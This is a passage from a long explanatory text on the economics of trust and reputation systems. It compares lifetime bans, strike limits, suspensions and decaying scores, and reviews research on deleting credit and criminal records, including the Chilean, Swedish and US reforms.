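Fudenberg and colleagues also calculated what each rule would earn against the mix of rules that people used. With a benefit of 8, tit for two tats earned the most of any rule in use, at 29.7 points per game. Tit for tat earned 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and always defecting 21.0. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, which would have earned 25.4.

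These figures support leniency more strongly than forgiveness. A "lenient grim" player, who waited for three bad rounds and then never cooperated again, earned 29.2, almost as much as the best rule. With a benefit of 4, the highest-earning rule in use was a lenient grim one. This may be because the games were short, so giving up "forever" often meant only a few rounds. In a relationship of many years, a player who never resumed cooperation would lose much more.

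Lenient players can also be exploited. With the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs, someone who defects on a tit-for-two-tats player every second round would alternately earn 5 and 3, an average of 4 per round. In the experiment, rules that defected in the first round and then played leniently would have earned slightly more than any rule in use, but hardly anyone seems to have tried them. Leniency might earn less among players with more time to look for ways to exploit it.

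FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a 2016 replication by Camerer and co-authors. It succeeded, meaning that it found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

### When partners change often

In the experiment, a player who cheated one partner could start over with the next, who did not know about the cheating. If traders rely only on their own memories, a cheat loses at most the future business of the person he cheated.

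If Omar's survival probability is 0.9, he can expect nine more deals after this one. If he has nine partners and meets them at random, he can expect only one of those deals to be with Nina. Cheating her gains him 2 now, but if she plays grim trigger, he loses 2 in each later deal with her. Her threat can therefore deter him only if he has nine partners or fewer. With ten, he does better by cheating even if she never forgives him.

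Rules milder than grim trigger stop deterring defection at a smaller number of partners. Tit for tat deters a single defection only if the chance of meeting the same partner again is at least two thirds, which is true here if Omar has up to four partners. Nina can safely forgive at most 26% of defections if she is Omar's only partner, 19% if he has two and 4% if he has four. If he has five to nine, she would need a rule close to grim trigger, under which a single accident could end their trade for good.

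Nina's memory is useful to her even when it doesn't deter Omar. She saw what he sent, so nobody can mislead her with bought praise or a false complaint. She may also know that a storm delayed his last parcel, which a stranger's rating might leave out. If she decides that he is dishonest, she can stop dealing with him. But his next partner learns nothing from her experience unless she passes it on. A public record of betrayals would then have to include accidental betrayals as well as deliberate ones.

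## Choosing between a lifetime ban, a strike limit, a suspension and a decaying score

A truster who sees a black mark on a public record has to decide how much weight to give it. He could permanently refuse to deal with anyone who has one, or allow several before refusing. He could also refuse for a fixed time, or use a score in which old marks gradually count for less. Harsher rules deter more betrayals but do more harm when a mark is false.

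### How many marks to allow

In the model of Aperjis and colleagues, trusters are strangers who see only how many black marks a trustee has. In one example, a trustee has a 0.98 probability of surviving each period, so she can expect a career of 50 periods. Her temptation in each deal is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 30. A truster deals with her only if she is at least 50% likely to honour the deal, so she must resist temptations up to 15.

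Whether she does depends on what another mark would cost her. Let v(k) be what she can expect to earn over the rest of her career if k more marks would exclude her for good, with v(0) = 0. She honours a deal if the temptation is no higher than

x(k) = s(1 − q − r) × [v(k) − v(k − 1)]

This is the future income she would lose if marked, multiplied by her chance of still being in the market and by how much a betrayal raises her chance of being marked.

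Suppose the record contains no errors. If one more mark would exclude her, she can earn 50 by staying honest, so a mark costs her 0.98 × 50 = 49. No temptation is that large, so she never betrays. If two more marks would exclude her, her career is worth about 75, because she can give in to one large temptation without being excluded. A mark would reduce this to 50, so it costs her about 0.98 × 25 = 24.5. The table shows the results of repeating this calculation for a limit of ten.

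| Marks so far | Cost of the next mark | Deals she honours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 52% |
| 1 | 16.1 | 54% |
| 3 | 17.7 | 59% |
| 5 | 19.7 | 66% |
| 7 | 22.4 | 75% |
| 8 | 24.5 | 82% |
| 9 | 49.0 | 100% |

She behaves better as she nears the limit because each mark leaves her with fewer to spare. With a limit of 11, she would honour only 49.5% of deals while her record was clean. Trusters would then refuse her, and since everyone starts with a clean record, trade would never begin. With no limit, a mark would have no consequences for her, and she would give in to every temptation.

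Ten is therefore the highest limit that can work in this example. Lowering s to 0.96 halves the expected career and reduces the highest workable limit to five. False marks usually reduce that limit too, and it reaches zero at the 23% rate mentioned earlier. But a false-mark rate of 1% raises it from 10 to 11, because a trustee who might receive a mark by accident can have more reason to avoid earning others.

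Aperjis and colleagues find that trusters can raise the limit on marks as a trustee completes more deals, but never above the highest limit that works without counting deals. Even a trustee with a thousand honest deals behind her still has to fear the next mark. If she could take 20 more marks before reaching the limit, she would start cheating.

EachNet, a Chinese auction site, used a similar rule and expelled sellers after three warnings. Under California's "three strikes" law, people can face life in prison for a third felony. Aperjis and colleagues cite research by Iyengar that found less criminal activity among people with earlier strikes. This fits their model, but they note that it doesn't account for differences in the severity of crimes or the possibility that offenders move to another state.

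### Why the two sides want different limits

Trustees want the highest limit that still works, because it lets them trade for longer and give in to more temptations. For trusters, a lower limit makes each trustee more careful but leaves fewer trustees they can safely deal with.

Without errors, a limit of one is ideal for trusters in the example above, because nobody betrays and nobody loses her good standing. A truster earns 1 per meeting under that limit, compared with about 0.71 under a limit of ten. A new trustee prefers a limit of ten because it raises her expected career earnings from 50 to about 226.

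If 10% of honest deals earn a false mark, a limit of one works badly for both sides. Solving the equations shows that it would leave only about 5% of trustees in good standing at any time. Trusters would do best with a limit of six, and trustees with a limit of seven.

The preferred limits also depend on how large the temptations are. Aperjis and colleagues give an example with s = 0.95, a missed-betrayal rate of 10% and a false-mark rate of 1%.

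| Largest temptation | Limit trusters prefer | Limit trustees prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 49 to 82 | 3 | 3 |

A limit chosen to maximise a weighted total of both sides' earnings provably always falls within the range between the two sides' preferred limits. A marketplace might choose the limit differently, for example to maximise its own revenue.

### How long a suspension must last

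A suspension costs a trustee only the deals she would have made while it lasted. If she faces the same temptation every time and the record has no errors, a suspension of T periods deters her as long as

x ≤ s + s² + … + s^T = s(1 − s^T)/(1 − s)

At s = 0.9, a three-period suspension deters temptations up to 2.4, a ten-period suspension up to 5.9, and a lifetime ban up to 9.

When temptations vary, the suspension must be long enough for the trustee to honour at least half of her deals. Aperjis and colleagues calculate the shortest one that works if every black mark leads to a suspension:

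T* = ln(1 − (1/s − 1)/((1 − r − q)g − q))/ln s, rounded up

Here g = (1 + average excess) / median temptation, where a temptation's excess is the amount by which it exceeds the median, or zero if it is below the median. For temptations between 0 and 30, the median is 15 and the average excess is 3.75, so g = 4.75/15, or about 0.317.

With s = 0.98, the results are:

| False-mark rate (q) | Missed-betrayal rate (r) | Shortest suspension that works |
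|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 periods |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 periods |
| 0.2 | 0 | 24 periods |
| 0 | 0.4 | 6 periods |

Both kinds of error require a longer suspension. False marks matter more because they will send the trustee back into suspension even if she never betrays anyone, so returning to good standing is worth less to her. At a false-mark rate of about 22.5%, the required suspension becomes infinite, and above that rate even a lifetime ban isn't enough.

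Suspensions can be shorter when temptations vary more around the same median and average. A trustee who expects an occasional very large temptation has more to lose from a suspension, because they might be suspended when it comes.

T* is only the minimum that makes trade possible. With no errors and a four-period suspension, the trustee honours 54% of her deals, so trusters gain very little. A suspension of 47 periods would deter her from breaking a deal at any temptation up to 30, as a lifetime ban would.

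Trusters also need to know when a trustee received each mark. If they see only that she has one, they can't tell whether she has already served her suspension. A marketplace that shows only the last three periods of a trustee's history can't support a four-period suspension, and in this example nobody would trust anyone. The marketplace could show the dates of marks or whether a trustee is currently suspended.

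The next table compares strike limits and suspensions when s is 0.98, 10% of honest deals get a false mark and every betrayal is recorded. It comes from solving the same equations. The truster's gain includes meetings in which he refuses to deal and earns nothing.

| Rule | Trustees in good standing | Deals honoured | Truster's gain per 100 meetings | Trustee's expected career earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
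| Lifetime ban after one mark | 5% | 67% | 1.6 | 23 |
| Lifetime ban after six marks | 23% | 60% | 4.5 | 122 |
| 8-period suspension after each mark | 21% | 54% | 1.5 | 122 |
| 20-period suspension after each mark | 12% | 61% | 2.6 | 62 |

The six-mark limit gives trustees as much as an eight-period suspension does, but trusters gain three times as much from it. A new trustee honours about 54% of her deals under either rule. Under the six-mark limit, this rises to 67% by the time she has five marks, while under the suspension it stays the same because she faces the same penalty each time.

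This comparison assumes that all trustees are alike and that victims always report betrayals. But Ali and Miller showed that a permanent ban can give victims a reason not to report, and that a temporary ban can remove that reason.

### Why random pardons did worse

Random forgiveness can stop an accident from turning into a feud between two regular partners. Aperjis and colleagues tested whether it also helps when strangers rely on a public record.

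In one example, s is 0.96, temptations again range from 0 to 30, and there are no errors. With a limit of three marks, a new trustee can expect to earn 71.5 over her career, and a truster earns 0.28 per meeting. If each mark instead brings a lifetime ban with a probability of about 28%, and otherwise has no effect, the trustee can expect to earn the same amount, but the truster earns only 0.087 per meeting.

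A new trustee honours 65% of her deals under either rule. Under the strike limit, she honours 74% after her first mark and 91% after her second. Under random exclusion, a pardon returns her to the same position as before, so she still honours only 65%. Random exclusion also removes some trustees after their first betrayal who would have become more reliable with a warning.

A second version counts marks but resets the count to zero at random. When the record contained false marks and the limit was one, some resets made both sides better off. But a higher limit without resets helped both sides more.

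Aperjis and colleagues conjecture that random pardons can't improve on the best strike limits. This held in every example they tried, but pardons might do better with other kinds of temptation.

The results of a marketplace simulation in Binmad and Li's *Improving the Efficiency of an Online Marketplace by Incorporating Forgiveness Mechanism* (2017) supported forgiveness. The simulation has 100 buyers and 50 sellers. In each period, the program makes between five and 20 sellers defective at random. Sellers start with a reputation of 0.5, and buyers consider them untrustworthy when it falls below zero. In the unforgiving market, a buyer who meets an untrustworthy seller looks for another, at a cost of 10 per switch, and gives up after three attempts. In the forgiving market, he may deal with the untrustworthy seller if her forgiveness value is high enough and she has not already used two chances.

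With 20 defective sellers, up to 50% of possible deals succeeded in the forgiving market, compared with 22% in the unforgiving one. The forgiving market also had about half as many untrustworthy sellers.

The forgiveness value is meant to reflect the seller's intent, history and apology, the severity of the harm, and how much buyers need her. But Binmad and Li gave each of these factors a random value in the experiment, so they did not test whether the formula picks the right sellers to forgive. Because defects were random too, a seller who failed in one period was no more likely than anyone else to fail in the next, and refusing her did not protect buyers. Sellers also couldn't respond to a more forgiving market by cheating more often.

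The results show that a market can lose many good deals by excluding people over accidents, but not how forgiving it can safely be when sellers choose whether to cheat. A better test would follow Hazard and Singh (2009), who measured how reputation systems respond to an agent that tries to maximise its own gain.

### When some trustees are worse than others

With a limit of ten marks, a trustee with nine is the safest to deal with, but only because all trustees in the model are otherwise alike. If trustees differ in honesty or self-control, the most reliable ones will tend to have few marks, even if each trustee becomes more careful after receiving one.

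The number of deals then also matters. Suppose 95% of trustees are reliable and earn a false mark in 5% of their deals. The other 5% always cheat, and 80% of their betrayals earn a mark. A trustee with three marks in three deals is 99.5% likely to be a cheat. One with three marks in ten deals is 0.4% likely to be a cheat, because a habitual cheat would almost certainly have more. A strike limit that ignores the number of deals treats both trustees the same way.

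Differences between trustees also make a generous rule more harmful. A habitual cheat doesn't become more careful near the limit, so she keeps betraying people until she reaches it or leaves. At s = 0.98, and with no missed betrayals, she betrays an average of about nine people under a limit of ten marks. With a four-period suspension after each mark, she betrays about ten over her career. A 24-period suspension reduces this to 2.5, and a lifetime ban after one mark reduces it to one.

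Pardons need more care for the same reason. A random pardon is as likely to go to a habitual cheat as to someone who made one mistake. A market can distinguish between them by basing pardons on evidence, such as proof that a parcel was lost in the post. But a rule designed only to remove bad trustees may be too lenient on those who look reliable but are waiting for a large temptation. A market with both problems needs a limit low enough to deter ordinary trustees and a way to notice when marks arrive unusually fast.

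### Scores that give old deals less weight

A score can take account of both good and bad deals. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a trader's record to estimate the chance that her next deal will go well:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

A trader's score is the number of good deals plus 1, divided by the total number of deals plus 2. A newcomer has a score of 0.5, and a trader with seven good deals and one bad one has a score of 8/10, or 0.8. Adding the 1 and 2 keeps a trader with a single good deal from getting a perfect score.

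Old deals may be weak evidence of how a trader behaves now, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old counts of good and bad deals by this factor. All deals count equally if the factor is 1, and only the latest counts if it is 0.

Suppose the factor is 0.9. After a long run of good deals, the good count settles at 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which is 10. The score is then 11/12, or 0.917, and no trader can do better. A failure reduces the good count to 9 and raises the bad count to 1, so the score falls to 10/12, or 0.833. After n further good deals it is

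(11 − 0.9ⁿ)/12

This passes 0.9 again after 16 good deals.

A trader who knows the formula can space out her cheating to keep her score acceptable. If she cheats once in every 20 deals, her score falls to 0.822 after each betrayal and recovers to 0.904 before the next. If customers accept any score of at least 0.8, she never loses a sale. She could even cheat once in every 12 deals without falling below 0.8, so the score does not deter cheating at or below that rate.

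ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the basic beta model assumes a trader's chance of success never changes. A forgetting factor helps if she gradually becomes better or worse, but not if she chooses when to cheat, for example by honouring many small deals and cheating on large ones. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

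Each of the following remedies makes it harder to cheat once in 20 deals, but has a cost.

| Remedy | Effect on the cheat | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use a factor of 0.99 | Her score stays between 0.936 and 0.946, compared with 0.990 for a perfect record | If a reliable trader starts cheating everyone, her score takes 69 deals to fall below 0.5, compared with 7 before |
| Use 0.99 for failures and 0.9 for successes | After one failure, she needs 150 good deals to pass 0.9 again | An honest trader takes just as long to recover from an accident |
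| Weight each result by the value of the deal | If she honours $10 deals and cheats on $200 ones, her score stays between 0.29 and 0.73 | Customers with small orders have less say |
| Add a limit of three marks that never expire | She is out of the market after 60 deals | An honest trader with a 5% false-mark rate reaches the limit after 60 deals on average |

Weighting each rating by the value of the deal, which Jøsang and Ismail suggest as an option, is the most useful remedy against a trader who builds up a score with low-value deals. It helps less if all her deals are worth about the same.

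None of these remedies can distinguish a trader who cheats in 5% of her deals from an honest one who receives false marks in 5% of hers. With a decay factor of 0.9, both have an average score of 0.875. If the cheat chooses her victims at random, their records will look the same. The marketplace then has to investigate individual complaints or attach a penalty to every mark, such as a suspension or a forfeited bond.

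A low score can also become permanent by accident. The beta score changes only when a trader completes a deal. If everyone refuses to deal with her because her score is below 0.8, waiting won't raise it. She needs a few small or supervised deals to recover, or a score that also changes with time.

### How a decay rate sets the length of a suspension

If marks lose weight over time, refusing anyone whose total is above a set limit amounts to suspending them. Aperjis and colleagues show this with a score that gives recent marks more weight. Suppose a new mark's weight starts at 1 and falls by 10% each period, and trusters refuse anyone whose marks total more than 0.66. A trustee who gets her first mark must wait four periods before they accept her again, because 0.9³ is 0.73 and 0.9⁴ is just under 0.66.

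If a mark keeps a share d of its weight each period, and trusters accept a total of up to w, the first suspension lasts

T = ln w/ln d, rounded up

At a false-mark rate of 20%, the market needs a 24-period suspension. It could get one by lowering the accepted total to about 0.08, or by keeping that total at 0.66 and letting marks lose only about 1.7% of their weight each period. The designer should calculate the resulting suspension instead of choosing a decay rate because it seems reasonable.

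Slow decay also punishes repeated betrayals more. If a trustee earns a second mark as soon as she returns, the old mark still counts, so her total weight is about 1.59 and she must wait nine periods.

Sellers can also exploit a score that decays with time. Aperjis and colleagues note that in 2010, eBay kept information about sold items available for 90 days. A seller who cheated on one very expensive item could stop selling until buyers could no longer see its price. She would at least lose some trade while she waited, unlike a seller who honours many small deals.

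### Penalties that grow, and bans with conditions for return

Communities that share a pasture or an irrigation system often start with small penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied long-lasting communities that managed shared resources and found that most used "graduated sanctions", which depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. In some Japanese villages, people who broke the rules for common land paid small fines in cash or sake to the guards who caught them. Villages could also take offenders' tools and horses until they paid a fine, and could eventually ostracise or banish them.

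Ostrom gives several reasons for a light first penalty. Someone who breaks a rule once may have made a mistake or faced an emergency, and a heavy fine could make him resentful and less willing to cooperate. He still learns from a small fine that the guards noticed, and everyone else sees that people who break the rules get caught.

A strike limit resembles graduated sanctions because early strikes serve as warnings. But the villages Ostrom studied could penalise a first offence immediately, while a first strike only brings exclusion closer. Villagers also knew each other and could often find out why somebody had broken a rule. Strangers in an online market usually can't, so the market may need a stronger first penalty. Ostrom's cases show that graduated sanctions are common in lasting communities, but not how much the sanctions helped those communities last.

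The World Bank usually sanctions contractors who commit fraud with "debarment with conditional release", which bars them from Bank-financed contracts for a minimum period. That period is normally three years, but it can be longer or shorter depending on the case. To return, the contractor must also show that it has put an adequate compliance programme into practice, so the exclusion can last longer than the minimum. The Bank can also use lighter sanctions, such as a public reprimand, or debar a company permanently. Under a 2010 agreement, five development banks generally enforce each other's debarments if they last more than a year.

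The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has traditionally set a general limit of three years on debarment. An official can extend a debarment to protect the government, but not solely because of the facts that led to the original decision. The official can also shorten it if, for example, new evidence appears, a court overturns the conviction, or the company has a genuine change of ownership or management. American officials use "suspension" to mean a temporary exclusion during an investigation or court case, rather than a fixed penalty after a proven offence.

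Under the American rules, the stated purpose of debarment is to protect the government, not to punish the company. By that standard, a company that has replaced dishonest managers can safely return early. But early return also weakens deterrence. Suppose a company bids for one contract of the same value each year and has a 90% chance of surviving to the next year. A three-year exclusion deters it from fraud worth up to 2.4 times its honest profit on a contract, compared with 9 times for a lifetime ban. If it expects to return after one year by changing its managers, the exclusion deters only fraud worth up to 0.9 times that profit.

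The World Bank's conditions avoid some of this loss because the company must serve a minimum term and show that it has changed. These conditions work only if officials can tell a real compliance programme from one that exists only on paper. A debarred contractor may also try to carry on through a related firm, as in phoenixing, so both systems can extend a debarment to affiliates.

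## When bad records should be deleted

A trader who has served a suspension may come back with the black mark still on her record. If trusters can see it, some will keep refusing to deal with her, so the penalty lasts as long as the mark does. Many countries therefore limit how long a bad record stays visible, even when it is accurate.

| Record | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Personal bankruptcy, United States | 10 years |
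| Most other unpaid debts, United States | 7 years |
| Default on a loan, United Kingdom | 6 years |
| Missed payment by a private person, Sweden | 3 years |
| Prison sentence of up to 1 year, England and Wales | 1 year after the sentence ends |
| Prison sentence of more than 1 and up to 4 years, England and Wales | 4 years after the sentence ends |
| Longer prison sentence, England and Wales, except for some serious offences | 7 years after the sentence ends |

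The American limits come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Swedish limit from the Credit Information Act, and the British credit limit from guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office. The limits for prison sentences come from the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, in the form that took effect in October 2023. The American act sets no time limit for criminal convictions, and its limits don't apply to loans of $150,000 or more or to jobs that pay at least $75,000.

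When Congress debated the American limits in 1969 and 1970, supporters said that people needed a fresh start and that old information might be unreliable. They also mentioned the shortage of computer storage. Opponents said that deletion would weaken the penalty for not paying and make honest borrowers subsidise dishonest ones.

### A second chance and a weaker threat

*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) models both sides of this debate. Borrowers in the model need a new loan every period. Some are safe, and their projects always succeed. The others are risky, and effort improves their chances but never guarantees success. Lenders see only each borrower's past repayments and defaults.

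In one example, a project needs a loan of 1 and returns 3 if it succeeds. A risky borrower succeeds 43% of the time if he makes an effort, which costs him 0.15, and a third of the time if he doesn't. Effort raises his chance of success by just under 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if success leaves him at least about 1.55 better off than failure.

A default reveals that the borrower is risky. To break even on him, lenders would have to charge 1/0.43, or about 2.33, even if he made an effort. A successful project would then leave him only 0.67, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile. Without effort, the project returns slightly less than the loan on average, so nobody lends to him again. Cancelling his old debt doesn't solve this, because lenders still know he is risky.

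If the credit bureau deletes the default, he looks like any other borrower with a clean file. Some of those borrowers are safe, so lenders charge him less, and he again has a good name to lose. Both give him more reason to make an effort. But borrowers who haven't yet failed now have less to fear from failing. If the bureau deletes each default with probability q, a risky borrower makes an effort only if

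effort cost / added chance of success ≤ profit from success now + β(V₁ − qV₀)

V₁ is the value of his future loans after a success, V₀ is their value if his record stays as it is, and β is the weight he gives to the next period. Raising q makes the right-hand side smaller, so effort becomes harder to sustain.

With β at 0.95 and 5% of new borrowers safe, total gains are highest when the bureau deletes 63.5% of defaults. Deletion also lowers the share of safe borrowers among those with empty files from 5% to 2.9%, and a risky borrower needs two successes before he starts making an effort, up from one without deletion.

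Real laws usually require defaults to be deleted from the record after a fixed time. Elul and Gottardi show that deleting them after τ periods has a similar effect if β to the power τ replaces q. Since 0.95⁹ is about 0.63, the best rule in the example roughly corresponds to deleting defaults after nine periods.

The numbers in this example are favourable to deletion, since a loan to a risky borrower who makes no effort destroys only 0.0001 of value, while a loan to one who makes an effort creates 0.14. Deletion never helps if effort is too hard, because the extra loans then go to people who won't make it. It also never helps if effort guarantees success, because every default is then the borrower's own fault. This argument therefore applies to marks that may reflect bad luck, such as a late delivery, but gives little reason to delete the record of a seller who took the money and sent nothing.

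No lender would voluntarily ignore a default, so Elul and Gottardi conclude that deletion needs regulation. In January 2007, 113 countries had credit bureaus, and more than 90% of them limited how long the bureaus could report defaults. However, deleting a default from a bureau's files doesn't remove it from the records of the borrower's old bank.

### How permanent records can empty a market

A deliberate cheat may still deserve a second chance if people change. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers whose quality changes at random, for example because a business gets new managers. It finds that if the average seller isn't good enough for buyers to risk dealing with a stranger, permanent records eventually end all trade. After a bad mark, a seller's chance of being good rises back towards the average but never above it, so buyers never accept her again. Every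 seller eventually has a bad spell, so all of them end up excluded.

Suppose a good item is worth 2 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. At any time 40% of sellers are good, so an item from a random seller is worth only 0.8. A seller whom buyers accept trades about once a year, and her quality is redrawn about once every ten years. The marketplace records only bad deals and deletes each record after a fixed time. Solving the model for the long run gives these results:

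| Years a bad record is kept | Sellers without a bad record | Good sellers among them | Yearly gain per 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | No trade |
| 1 | 70% | 57% | 9 |
| 7 | 42% | 80% | 25 |
| 20 | 27% | 87% | 20 |
| 50 | 14% | 88% | 11 |
| Forever | 0% | – | 0 |

Keeping bad records for longer gives buyers a better but smaller group to choose from. The gain is highest when records are kept for about seven years. If quality changed twice as often, the best period would be about five years.

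Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also recommend deleting good records quickly when average quality is low. Sellers with lasting good records can leave the group without records, and if the best sellers leave, buyers stop taking a chance on the rest. Elul and Gottardi conclude instead that the bureau should keep successes and delete failures. In their model, borrowers never change type, and a lasting record of success rewards effort. The choice therefore depends on whether a marketplace mainly needs to keep learning about changing sellers or to give sellers a reason to work hard. The seven-year figure doesn't account for deterrence, since sellers in that example can't choose their quality.

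### What happens to a reputation with a long history

Keeping every record doesn't make a good reputation permanent either. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) consider buyers who think a seller may be incorruptible but see only imperfect evidence of what she does. They prove that buyers will eventually find out if she is in fact an ordinary profit-seeker who would cheat in a one-off deal.

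Suppose a complaint follows 5% of honest deals and 80% of dishonest ones, and buyers think a seller is either incorruptible or a habitual cheat. If they are 50% sure she is incorruptible, one complaint reduces their confidence to 6%. If a long history has made them 99.9% sure, the same complaint reduces it only to 98.4%. A seller with an excellent history can therefore cheat now and then with almost no damage to her reputation at first, but the complaints build up and over time show buyers that she is not incorruptible.

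A patient seller can profit from her reputation until it fades, which may take a very long time. Cripps and colleagues argue that reputations can matter in the long run only if something, such as changes in the sellers, keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty.

Deleting old records also renews uncertainty, but it can let an opportunistic seller regain trust and cheat again. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014), each new buyer sees only the seller's last few deals. If one of them was a betrayal, he knows that she is an opportunist, but he may still trust her a little because she wants to finish rebuilding her record. Buyers trust her more after each honest deal. Once the betrayal drops out of view, new buyers can't tell her from an honest seller, so she cheats one of them and starts again. The earlier buyers profit even though they know she is an opportunist, while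 a later buyer who doesn't know bears the loss.

A short record can thus produce spells of good behaviour that end in a betrayal, but a longer one isn't always better. In a related model from *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022), buyers see how often a seller took each action in recent periods, but not in what order. With a longer record, more buyers see each betrayal, but each of them knows less about when it happened, which can weaken their reason to punish it.

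Hiding the order can also help. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, find that temporary exclusion can unravel if trusters know exactly when each mark will expire. Suppose a mark lasts five periods, everyone refuses marked trustees, and s is 0.9. A trustee in her last marked period has as much to lose as one with a clean record, because she can trade again next period if she behaves but loses five periods of trade, worth 3.7, if she betrays someone. A truster can safely deal with her, so he does. But then the mark excludes her for only four periods, and the same reasoning applies to the fourth.

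A trustee in her first marked period will miss the next four periods of trade whatever she does, so another betrayal would lose her only one more, worth 0.59 today. If trusters can see that a trustee has a mark but not how old it is, they can't tell her from one whose mark is about to expire, and they have reason to refuse both. A marketplace that uses suspensions may therefore do better to show only that a mark is active, and not its date.

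A party should not decide whether its own bad records are deleted. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies traders who can erase parts of their own records before they meet a new partner. If partners can't tell how long a trader has been in the market, and so how long her record should be, traders who expect to stay long almost never cooperate.

### What happened when lenders lost information

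American credit bureaus remove bankruptcy records after ten years, so researchers can see how lenders respond. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed borrowers through the removal. Among those with few other problems on file, credit scores rose by 19% and card limits by $1,800, according to Elul and Gottardi's summary.

The improvement didn't last. Musto found that these borrowers later had lower scores and missed more payments than their new scores predicted. The record of a ten-year-old bankruptcy was therefore still useful to lenders, and Musto describes removing it as market efficiency in reverse. Elul and Gottardi reply that the extra defaults don't show that removal is a bad policy, because some of the new loans may have financed worthwhile projects. Judging the policy also requires knowing how it affected everyone else.

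In 2012, a Chilean law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), Liberman, Neilson and colleagues used machine learning and data on every bank borrower in the country to predict each person's risk of default with and without the deleted records. They then compared how borrowing changed for people whose predicted risk was higher without those records and for people whose predicted risk was lower.

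Deleting records of default can raise the predicted risk of someone who has never defaulted. Suppose 100 applicants look the same to a bank once it can't see past defaults. Twenty-five have defaulted before and have a 30% risk of doing so again, while the other 75 have a 6% risk. The average is 12%. If a defaulter repays nothing and the bank has no other costs, it has to charge everybody 13.6% interest to break even, instead of 6.4% for the reliable borrowers and 43% for the others. Some reliable borrowers will decide not to borrow, which raises the average risk further.

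Liberman and colleagues found that people whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, and people whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Those hurt were mostly poorer people who had not defaulted but had short borrowing histories, so banks had little else to judge them by. Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kinds of people they are meant to help.

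The Chilean law is a harsher test of deletion than an ordinary time limit. It selected defaults by size instead of age, so banks lost recent, informative records along with stale ones. It covered about two thirds of borrowers in default, according to *Measuring the Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, another paper on the reform. Because it was a one-time amnesty, it can't show how people would behave if they knew in advance that their defaults would be deleted.

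A smaller deletion in the United States in 2017 had smaller effects. Credit bureaus removed court judgments over unpaid debts and other public records, except bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that a year later, people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, but so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common.

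Sweden's credit bureaus used to delete missed payments at the end of the third calendar year after they occurred. From 2003 they had to delete them after exactly three years, so they kept each record for about six months less on average. Bos and Nakamura, in *Should defaults be forgotten?*, found that lenders became stricter with people who had poor histories and more borrowers defaulted, but total lending rose. Sweden removed only the oldest information, which may be why lending rose there but fell in Chile.

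Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used the same reform to study employment. Under the reform, otherwise similar people carried the mark for different lengths of time, depending on when they had missed a payment. An additional year with the mark reduced employment by 3 percentage points and yearly earnings by about $1,000. The loss of credit was only a quarter as large as the loss of earnings. The people in the study had all borrowed from pawnbrokers, so the effect may be smaller for people with more savings. Still, the result suggests that a designer who counts only a mark's effects in the market where it was issued can miss most of the harm.

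### When an old offence stops predicting a new one

Employers often ask about criminal records because they expect past offenders to offend again. Reoffending becomes less likely the longer a person stays out of trouble. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura measured how long the extra risk lasts. They used more than 25 years of records on about 88,000 people who were first arrested in New York State in 1980.

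Their method has three steps:

1. For each year since the first arrest, take only the people whom police have not arrested again.
2. Calculate what share of them police arrest in the following year. Statisticians call this the hazard.
3. Find the point at which the hazard falls to the arrest rate of the general population at the same age.

For people first arrested at 18, this took 7.7 years for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. It took longer for people first arrested at a younger age.

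The average risk of rearrest among people with no new arrests can fall over time even if nobody reforms. Suppose half of first-time offenders have a 3% chance of arrest each year and half have a 30% chance, and these chances never change. The high-risk people tend to be rearrested sooner, so the group with no new arrests is increasingly made up of low-risk people.

| Years without another arrest | High-risk people among those still clean | Chance of arrest in the next year |
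|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 21% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

If the general population has a 5% chance of arrest, the record would be deleted after eight years. But the general population includes people with criminal records. If people who have never been arrested have a 2% chance, the past offenders' risk never falls quite that low. Blumstein and Nakamura found the same problem in real data, so they asked when the difference becomes small enough to ignore. In this example, an employer who accepts two percentage points of extra risk would stop looking at the record after ten years. A nursery might accept less extra risk than a warehouse, and so would look at the record for longer.

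The estimates also depend on arrest records. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and New York's files can miss arrests in other states, which makes some people look more law-abiding than they are. Rates of crime and policing have also changed since 1980, so the published estimates are less useful today than the method.

### Convictions set aside in Michigan

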